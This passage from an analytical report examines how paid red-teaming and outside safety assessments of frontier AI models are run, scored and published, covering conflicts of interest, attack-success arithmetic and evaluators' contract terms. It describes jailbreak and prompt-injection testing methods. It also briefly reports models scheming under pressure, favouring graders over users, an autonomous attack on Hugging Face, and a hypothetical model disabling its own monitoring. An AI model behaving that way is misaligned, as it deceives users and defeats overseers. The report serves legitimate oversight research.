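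The tie also matters to anyone who uses Gray Swan's work to compare developers. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the firm relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. If OpenAI's models are among the targets, Gray Swan has a connection to one of the developers whose models are being tested.

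### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire and OpenAI's interest in buying it

Goodfire, the interpretability company now working inside OpenAI, has also taken investment from Anthropic, a competing developer. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, which the venture firm Menlo Ventures led, according to Dataconomy (2025). Anthropic contributed only part of the $50 million, far less than Meta paid for its stake in Scale. It is unclear whether the investment gave Anthropic any influence over Goodfire.

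OpenAI considered a much larger deal, an acquisition of Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's models caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026. They discussed a possible partnership as well as a purchase. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

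The news came out on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced that Goodfire and the other assessors would "independently evaluate" its models, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from bad news about it. But if OpenAI bought Goodfire, Anthropic would presumably receive part of the price as a shareholder, and Goodfire's founders and staff would make a lot of money. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but it may still hope for a better offer, and $5 billion is likely to be far more than any fee for a few months of assessment.

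Readers of Goodfire's eventual findings would want to know about Anthropic's shares in the company, the talks, and above all whether the talks are really over. Anthropic's investment was public from the start, but its size was not. Journalists revealed the talks. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so readers could reasonably expect the published findings to address these matters.

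Goodfire may not be a special case. In October 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. Early talks often fail, but venture investors eventually need to sell their shares, and a testing firm's customers are among the richest potential buyers.

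Companies that don't develop frontier models also buy testing firms, as Beacon did with Haize Labs. In November, CrowdStrike, a large computer-security company, said it would buy the start-ups Fiddler and Dreadnode to add monitoring and testing of AI agents to its platform (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). Such a sale keeps a frontier developer from owning the tester, although the new owner may have other plans for the staff, as with Haize.

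### Do customers keep testers neutral?

People who work in this market can fairly reply that few people can test a frontier model well, and that those few tend to know each other, invest in each other's companies and sit on the same boards. Christiano is another example, since he was a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, when he joined Kolter's committee in September 2026. Excluding everyone with a tie to a tester would leave OpenAI's safety committee with less expertise. A firm that works for several competing developers also has a commercial reason to stay neutral, because any of them can leave if the firm favours another.

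Scale's experience supports part of this. Its largest customer planned to leave within days of the deal with Meta, before anyone had shown that Meta had misused anything, and OpenAI soon cut back too. Testing firms that watched this will have understood that selling a large stake to one developer could drive away the others.

Scale accepted the deal anyway. Meta paid about 70 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale that year. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since Meta bought shares and Google would have bought a year's supply of data, but the gap indicates how easily a developer can outbid a supplier's customers. The prospect of losing clients is probably better at deterring a firm from doing small favours for one developer than at deterring its owners from selling.

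Google and OpenAI were also protecting themselves. A developer will leave a supplier that might pass its plans to a competitor, and it would presumably object if the supplier ranked a competitor too high. It has much less reason to leave a firm that is a little too lenient with every client, because that harms the people who read the results, and they are not the firm's customers.

Smaller ties have not driven developers away. Anthropic and Meta both work with Gray Swan despite Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI has given Goodfire access to its models' internals despite Anthropic's investment in the firm. Perhaps these developers have examined the arrangements and found them sound. They may also have nowhere better to go, in which case the two parts of the reply conflict, because scarce expertise weakens a customer's threat to take its business elsewhere.

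Experts are scarce, which is a good reason to let people with ties to a developer do the testing, but the report should still disclose those ties. A couple of sentences naming the tester's owners, any developers that have invested in it and any directors it shares with a developer would take none of the experts' time.

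## How a paid test is run and how its scope shapes the result

Even a tester with no ties to the developer works within limits, many of which the developer sets. Gray Swan's sales material and contest rules and Anthropic's system cards show roughly how a paid test runs, from the first agreement to the published figure. Some of the choices made in that process can change an attack success rate severalfold.

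### Deciding what counts as a violation

The client names the risks it cares about. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers model builders an automated attacker adapted to their policies, and contests "scoped to your priority risk areas". The developer decides what its model is supposed to refuse, and Gray Swan turns that into scenarios. A developer may leave out a risk because another firm is covering it, or because it doesn't want to know how its model would perform.

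Each scenario needs a rule precise enough for a grader to apply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, describes 44 scenarios from a public contest. In one, an AI agent works as a medical clerk and must never show a patient someone else's records. In another, the agent sells insulin, and the law in the scenario caps the price at $35 a vial. The attack succeeds only if the agent sells at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Selling a hundred vials at that price would break the law but still count as a failed attack. A lower threshold could give a higher success rate from the same conversations.

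A model that refused every request would never commit a violation, but it would be useless. Gray Swan therefore set aside $10,000 in the 2025 contest for people who found over-refusals, cases where a model declines something it should do. Attack success rates don't count over-refusals, so a reader needs a second figure to tell whether a model with a low rate is still useful.

### Choosing the model and its safeguards

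The developer also decides what the tester may attack. On Arena, Gray Swan's public contest platform, people attack only models with their guardrails on. Kahn reports that the firm also runs private arenas for frontier developers, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails.

In 2026, Anthropic began requiring outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers switched on. It describes this as a security requirement for more capable models. When a classifier detects a possible cyber or biological danger, it can pass the request to an older model, which answers instead. The classifiers handle customers' requests the same way, so the test matches what customers would experience.

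Test results can change a lot when another model answers some of the requests. In one of the coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier determined which requests the model would answer, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic lists the combined result, 9.26%, under Fable 5.1. That is the right figure for a company deciding whether to buy the product. A researcher studying how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attack can use only its 369 answers, which are not a random sample because the classifier selected those requests.

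### Running the automated attacker

Next, the client and the tester presumably agree on how many attempts to allow and who or what will make them, since attempts cost money. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, consists of AI agents that improve their attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and human guidance. For Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on a set of scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newest models in the same scenarios. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. The test favours the attacker in two respects because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers seldom know the target's set-up and are more likely to be detected if they make repeated attempts.

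The results depend heavily on Shade's quality. Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from about 9% to 57%. Changing the attacker also reversed the order of two Claude models, as the table shows. Both models had extended thinking on, a setting that lets a model reason at length before it answers. The benchmark row gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, and the other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

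| Gray Swan test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark of prompt injections | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade, screen-based computer use | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Earlier Shade, coding | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger Shade, coding, with prompt-injection probes | 12.80% | 18.21% |

The probes in the last row are an extra safeguard that checks what an agent reads for hidden instructions. Opus 5 looks like the safer model for coding in the third row, but Fable 5.1 does in the fourth. Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor result against the earlier attacker almost entirely to requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Against the stronger attacker, too, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a breach.

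To Anthropic's credit, it published the 57% figure and plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. These results are for its September model. Anthropic released the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Running the public contest

Human attackers come through Arena, whose 2025 contest ran from 8 March to 6 April. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeding more than 62,000 times. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

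Gray Swan's prizes affected the data by giving contestants reasons to spend more time on some targets than others. It paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to produce every violation in a weekly round on a given model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also cautions that adding OpenAI's o3 late in the contest may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then the contestants had presumably had weeks of practice.

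Arena relaunched in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injections, Gray Swan's largest contest so far. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November. The targets are now agents that browse and act, and attacking them takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The new Arena has challenges for beginners and offers the best contestants a way into paid testing jobs.

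Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 participants, but far fewer attack in any one contest. An earlier Gray Swan contest on hijacking agents had just over 400 participants, who made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. That is still far more attackers than a developer could easily hire, but 400, rather than 23,000, is the relevant number for judging how hard people tried.

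### Turning attacks into a benchmark

A contest takes weeks, so Gray Swan also saves successful attacks and replays them against later models. For its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, it put the attacks from the 2025 contest through a stricter AI grader, then sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model, which left 4,700 attacks. For the newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which draws on later contests, it removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many of the contest models.

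A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models would be too easy for a strong one. Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in one contest. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

A model that took part in the contest is also at a disadvantage, because some of the benchmark's attacks were made to fit it. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not in the contests, but those models face only attacks that people designed for other models. A speaker from Gray Swan warned in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, that doing well on existing benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and Anthropic makes the same point about any fixed set of attacks. Its own results support this. In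 the benchmark's coding scenarios, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3%, even with 15 attempts, compared with 57% per attempt for the stronger Shade. The scenarios differ, but Shade's training on the scenarios it attacks probably explains much of such a wide gap.

### Grading and correcting the grades

The 2025 contest drew 1.8 million attempts, too many for people to read them all. An AI grader judged each submission first, and experts at the government institutes reviewed the cases that contestants appealed. On 2 April, four days before the contest closed, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the American institute would join the British one as a judge.

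Appeals correct grading mistakes in only one direction, because a contestant can win money by challenging a grader that missed a successful attack but has no reason to report one that counted a failure as a success. That may be why the researchers used a stricter grader before building the benchmark. In private testing, the tester judges severity and the developer has the opposite incentive, to question the successes, as when Anthropic reclassified one of Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks as permitted use. Neither kind of challenge is improper, but each tends to move the success rate in the challenger's favour unless someone also checks the undisputed cases.

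Even a finished benchmark can contain grading errors. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it and Gray Swan "identified and corrected grading issues" in ART, and warns that the new figures may differ from those in earlier cards. The note, which appears under a chart, does not give the size or direction of the changes. Gray Swan and Anthropic had good reason to work together, since a developer that sees its model fail a test for no apparent reason is well placed to spot a faulty grader. But the correction also gave Anthropic a part in regrading a test of its own model, and readers would need both the old and new scores to see whether it helped some models more than others.

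Gray Swan later found a different mistake in its own work. Anthropic had changed a default setting so that its newer models used thinking unless it was turned off, and Gray Swan's runs labeled "without thinking" had therefore used it. The published comparison would have been wrong even if the grader had judged every attack correctly. Anthropic disclosed the error in September and reported corrected results.

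### Reporting the result

At the end of a private test, Gray Swan gives the client reproducible transcripts, its severity judgments and the raw data on every attempt. The developer chooses which figures go in the system card, and the tester's freedom to publish separately depends on the contract. Even when every figure is accurate, the developer's choice can make results hard to compare across models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ART results for one, 10 and 100 attempts. For Fable 5.1, it gave results on the newer benchmark for one, 10 and 15 attempts. A reader following Claude models through 2026 cannot directly compare the 100-attempt and 15-attempt figures.

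### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. A developer could accurately describe the same model as resisting 99% of attacks or as failing against most attackers who try 100 times.

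Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. These figures predate the grading correction but are still useful for checking the formula. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

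The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If half of a model's scenarios have a 2% success rate per attempt and the other half are unbreakable, the average is still 1%. But after 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have broken about 49% of them, not the 87% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate.

In Anthropic's September results, Opus 5 with thinking turned off gave way in 100 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (3.57%) in the computer-use scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts would break any given scenario more than 99.9% of the time, and Shade should have broken all 14. It broke only four, and once it had an attack that worked in one of those, it could presumably repeat it successfully.

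Learning may have the opposite effect, raising the chance of success with each attempt, because a person who has failed 50 times knows more than a beginner. Nobody can therefore calculate the 200-attempt success rate from a published one-attempt rate, so the tester has to measure both.

If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the probability of 200 failures, (1 − p)^200, equal to 5% and solving for p. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the limit. At a true rate of 1.5%, an attacker with another 200 tries would very probably succeed at least once.

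Even that limit is less reliable when attempts are not independent. With extended thinking on, Mythos Preview withstood all of Shade's attempts in the coding scenarios in April. If there were 40 scenarios, as in September, that means 8,000 failed attempts, and the formula would put the true success rate below 0.04%. But the 200 attempts in each scenario may all have failed for the same reason. Counting each scenario as one observation gives no successes in 40, so up to about 7% of similar scenarios could still be breakable. Both limits apply only to the attacker that Gray Swan used that month.

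### Comparing two published rates

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. The 2025 contest produced at least three rates. Dividing the successful attacks by all attempts gives about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides by user sessions instead and reports an average of 12.7%. The contestants also eventually got every model to commit every type of violation, which is a rate of 100%.

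The two tests should also have used the same scenarios. In the contest, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. VentureBeat pointed out a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. Shade never broke the model in a coding environment in 200 attempts, but broke it 78.6% of the time on a screen-based system with the same number of attempts and no extra safeguards. An overall average depends heavily on how many scenarios of each kind the tester included.

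To compare two rates, the reader also needs to know how many attempts were made, where the attacks came from and whether the attacker could adapt them. The reader needs the model's exact version, settings and safeguards too, along with the version of the grader. If any of these differ, the gap between the rates may come from the tests instead of the models.

In Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with its competitors on the newer benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% at 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The models were not all tested under the same conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general classifiers on but without their special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other developers' models were tested in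 their publicly available form, including any extra safeguards. The result for Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, excludes the screen-based scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst.

These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of ninefold or more, so Fable 5.1 probably resisted these attacks better than its competitors. They matter more for close results, such as the 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for the older Fable 5. Opus 4.8 or another earlier model answered 60% of the requests in Fable 5's test, and attacks succeeded slightly less often on those requests than on the ones Fable 5 answered itself.

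## What the contracts say about payment and publication

A publication right is an evaluator's contractual freedom to publish findings without the developer's approval. If the evaluator uses it, readers can compare the figures in a system card with the evaluator's own account. Most testing contracts are private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator has this right. In November 2025, however, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, along with its policy on paying them.

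Assessors who accept payment from OpenAI receive a fee, subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI says it pays them because good testing needs stable funding. Payment never depends on results, but OpenAI can still choose whom to hire for the next model.

### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so individual contracts may contain other terms. In the excerpts, the tester is the "Supplier" and its results are "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts don't define work product, but it would normally cover transcripts, scores and written conclusions.

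Under the publication clause, the tester either keeps the right to use this material for research and publication or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. OpenAI presumably owns the material under some of these contracts, because otherwise the tester wouldn't need a licence. The tester can't use the material commercially or reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. It must also submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's review and written approval.

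The ban on commercial use suits a university better than a company, since a firm like Irregular publishes its findings partly to attract customers. OpenAI let Irregular publish a report on GPT-5, so it evidently doesn't treat every publication by a business as commercial, but the excerpts don't define "commercial".

The confidentiality clause covers anything the tester learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research, as well as the work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester must keep all this in strict confidence and use it only to perform services for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was entitled to pass on.

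A tester's findings are therefore confidential as soon as it makes them, even if they contain none of OpenAI's secrets. Because the terms are confidential too, a tester that failed to get approval might be unable to tell readers about the approval requirement. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts, but it chose which terms to include.

The publication clause also defines OpenAI's confidential information to include non-public models, their outputs and any work product that a tester creates by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the tester proposes to publish. This definition applies separately to each version and snapshot.

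Another passage ends confidentiality two years after the information was disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they are secret. It also lets a researcher include results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology in noncommercial publications. But the passage refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", never to a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement, and a commercial firm may not have these protections.

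### Three findings under the 2025 clauses

Suppose a firm working under the two "Supplier" clauses attacks a new OpenAI model for 200 hours shortly before release and finds no jailbreak. OpenAI can publish this result in the system card on launch day, because the excerpts don't limit how it uses the work. The firm can publish its own report once OpenAI approves it in writing, and OpenAI has good reason to approve a favorable result.

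OpenAI could also publish a summary that left out an important qualification, such as that the testers had tried attacks only in English. The firm could repeat the summary because it would be public, but it would need OpenAI's approval to add the qualification.

Suppose the firm finds that an early checkpoint of the model switches off its own monitoring during a test. OpenAI could report this in the system card, mention it only as a fault it had fixed, or leave it out. The firm could not disclose the finding without OpenAI's written permission. Releasing the model might not lift this restriction, because the public normally gets the final version, and the early checkpoint would remain non-public, as would a helpful-only version. If OpenAI cancelled the release and kept using the model internally, no "Supplier" clause would ever free the firm from this restriction.

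The two-year limit might eventually let the firm publish the fault, if its contract included that limit. But OpenAI could argue that the behaviour of an unreleased model is a trade secret, and the separate requirement for written approval has no end date in the excerpts. Even under the interpretation most favourable to the firm, readers would learn of the fault long after OpenAI had decided whether to release the model.

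A damaging finding about a released model is easier to publish under the "Researcher" passage than under the "Supplier" clauses. Suppose the firm discovers a reliable way to make a model already on sale reveal users' private data. Confidentiality would not prevent a noncommercial publication about it under the "Researcher" passage, but the "Supplier" clauses would still treat the finding as work product that needs written approval. A commercial firm would probably need OpenAI's consent to publish the finding, even though anyone with an account could discover it.

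OpenAI has much less control over this last finding, because an outsider with no contract could discover the same thing and publish it the next day. A short delay would also be sensible, since publishing the method before OpenAI fixed the fault would help thieves. But the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, list no grounds for refusal and provide no way to appeal.

OpenAI seems to have used these powers less strictly than the clauses allow. It lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after its review, and some of Apollo's published findings are unflattering. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several of the six frontier models it tested could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo also reported that its later joint work with OpenAI showed models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement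 learning progressed. OpenAI therefore does not block every embarrassing finding. It is harder to know how often it has refused approval or asked for softer wording, because the confidentiality clause would cover that too.

### The embedded assessments of November 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was describing its role in publication differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports on principles by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Under these principles, developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published, and they could request redactions. This is a weaker power than approving or rejecting the whole report.

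Under the principles, OpenAI also wants to broaden assessments to include its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each safety case combines specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether OpenAI's teams followed the conditions in the argument.

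Events that summer had made outside access a public issue. NPR reports that details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had shaken the field. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these pledges as part of a wider call by company leaders to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

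On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table sets out their assignments, drawing on OpenAI's descriptions and the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Unclear | Two reports, after redactions |
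| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | None, as METR refuses developers' money | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | A report on released models, after redactions |

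Transluce and OpenAI appear to define payment differently. Transluce says that it and its staff are accepting no payment, while OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and temporary workspace. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI counted subsidised use of its models as compensation. Transluce's description seems fair, since it can't pay salaries with computing time spent on OpenAI's models. But someone comparing two "unpaid" assessors would need to know whether each had covered its own computing costs.

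#### Scope and requests for access

According to OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities for the training run and decides which searches and experiments to try. It can sample checkpoints and examine records from training, testing and monitoring. Its freedom is limited by the choice of run and by the access, resources and safety arrangements that the two organisations agree on.

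Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce has access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

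#### Publication

Apollo has similar protection. The terms Mowshowitz quotes allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. It calls this right to describe its own conditions and limitations "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. The 2025 "Supplier" clauses, by contrast, made the terms themselves confidential.

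Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or records showing the gap. This rule protects OpenAI from a report based on a casual or mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

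Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can publicly say if these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Its announcement doesn't say whether it could publish those results if OpenAI later released the model. Apollo may have more freedom to publish such results, since one of its two planned reports will cover internal use.

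#### Disputes, conflicts and cooling-off periods

Transluce has to raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI before it can appeal to the company's executives and Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee. This procedure could correct an overcautious decision by a junior lawyer. But everyone who hears the appeal works for OpenAI or sits on the board of the foundation that controls it, so Transluce has no outside arbitrator.

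OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and must approve everyone who takes part. Security checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but OpenAI could reject a researcher because of past criticism and give confidentiality as the reason. Transluce's announcement includes no separate appeal over staff selection, although the general procedure for disputes about "other conditions" might cover it.

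OpenAI also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for the programme. Cooling-off rules generally make a person wait before moving between an assessing firm and the company it assessed. Without a wait, an employee of the firm who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to assess it leniently. The rule's usefulness depends on how long it lasts and whom it covers. A rule about individual jobs would not by itself stop OpenAI from buying the whole firm, which is the more obvious risk for Goodfire.

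### How the access compares with Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce describes the access it negotiated as "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

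Von Arx's point about conversations is the stronger of the two, because an outsider can request a document only after learning that it exists, and employees are most likely to mention it. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee with a serious concern can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety, which may make others more cautious whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

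One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he knows from experience what outside investigators at OpenAI need.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said OpenAI was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if these statements are true, assessors could still have much less access than an employee. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord,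 which he thinks it plausibly does.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and in September it had argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee. It accepted the pilot anyway, presumably because it expected to learn more from limited access than from none.

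The complaint is also good evidence that Apollo's right to describe its limits has some practical value. Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly within three weeks of announcing the project, while its staff still depended on OpenAI for access. Readers of the eventual reports will know to ask how much of OpenAI's training they cover. But the complaint doesn't supply the missing evidence, and researchers at Nightingale think the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

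### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR's shared exercise

Anthropic says it aims to let evaluators report on material it can't publish and to keep them financially independent. To compare these aims with OpenAI's clauses, a reader would need to know who decides what is secret, how long Anthropic can take to review a report, and what METR can say if it disagrees with Anthropic.

NPR describes a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly. The report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. It shows that an outside evaluator can publish worrying conclusions about Anthropic's internal work, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding it disputed.

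Even less information is available about Google DeepMind's terms. Accounts of its work with Irregular and Apollo cover the subject of the tests or the existence of a partnership, but not who approves publication. It is therefore unclear whether Google DeepMind's terms are stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

METR has also used a single procedure with several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote the public report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so its timing doesn't depend on when a company releases a model.

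Under this procedure, the companies controlled the release of particular facts, while METR wrote the conclusions. A company could weaken a conclusion by withholding the facts that supported it, but it had to do so fact by fact, which is harder than rejecting a whole report. Because the report covered several companies, one company's refusal would not necessarily have stopped METR from publishing the rest.

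### Where review turns into control

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication. It might reveal a working attack or a training detail that competitors would like to copy, and outside evaluators make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few weeks. Developers can address these concerns without deciding what the report concludes.

Correcting a report for confidentiality or accuracy can be hard to separate from changing its findings. If an assessor wrote in a draft that a model "tried to disable monitoring in 14 of 200 runs", OpenAI could properly ask the assessor to remove the name of an unreleased model, or to change 14 to 12 if the logs showed that two runs had been miscounted. OpenAI might also object to "tried", because the model may only have been deleting files to save space. That objection is partly about accuracy, and OpenAI might be right. But accepting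 it would also change the main finding, because the 12 runs would be alarming only if the model was trying to escape monitoring.

OpenAI says its 2025 review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its published clause requires written approval and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal to those two. If OpenAI and the assessor couldn't agree about the word "tried", the assessor would have to change it or not publish.

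The 2026 terms give assessors more protection. Transluce's editorial control should let it keep the word "tried" over OpenAI's objection, and Apollo's terms forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Because of the word "simply", OpenAI could still object to much of the evidence for such a finding on grounds of confidentiality, since most of what an assessor learns inside OpenAI is non-public. Apollo could then publish its conclusion and explain that some of the evidence had been redacted, but readers would have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

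The restriction on internal-only models leaves a larger gap. If Transluce found the monitoring fault in such a model, it could not tell the public, even though it had kept editorial control and taken no money. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete finding. This improves on the 2025 excerpts, which don't require OpenAI to show a tester's results to its board.

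## The argument that payment changes what is reported

A developer with the right to block a report may never have to use that right, because a tester that hopes for another contract may write a report that nobody at the developer would want to block.

Testers need repeat business from clients who can replace them, and outsiders cannot easily tell a good test from a poor one, so a tester gains by being lenient wherever leniency is hard to see. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar argument, citing the credit-rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, and add that the resulting bias may be unconscious. Because the argument concerns incentives, it gives reason to expect a tendency toward leniency across many reports, but it is not evidence that any particular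 report is lenient.

### Repeat business and the flat fee

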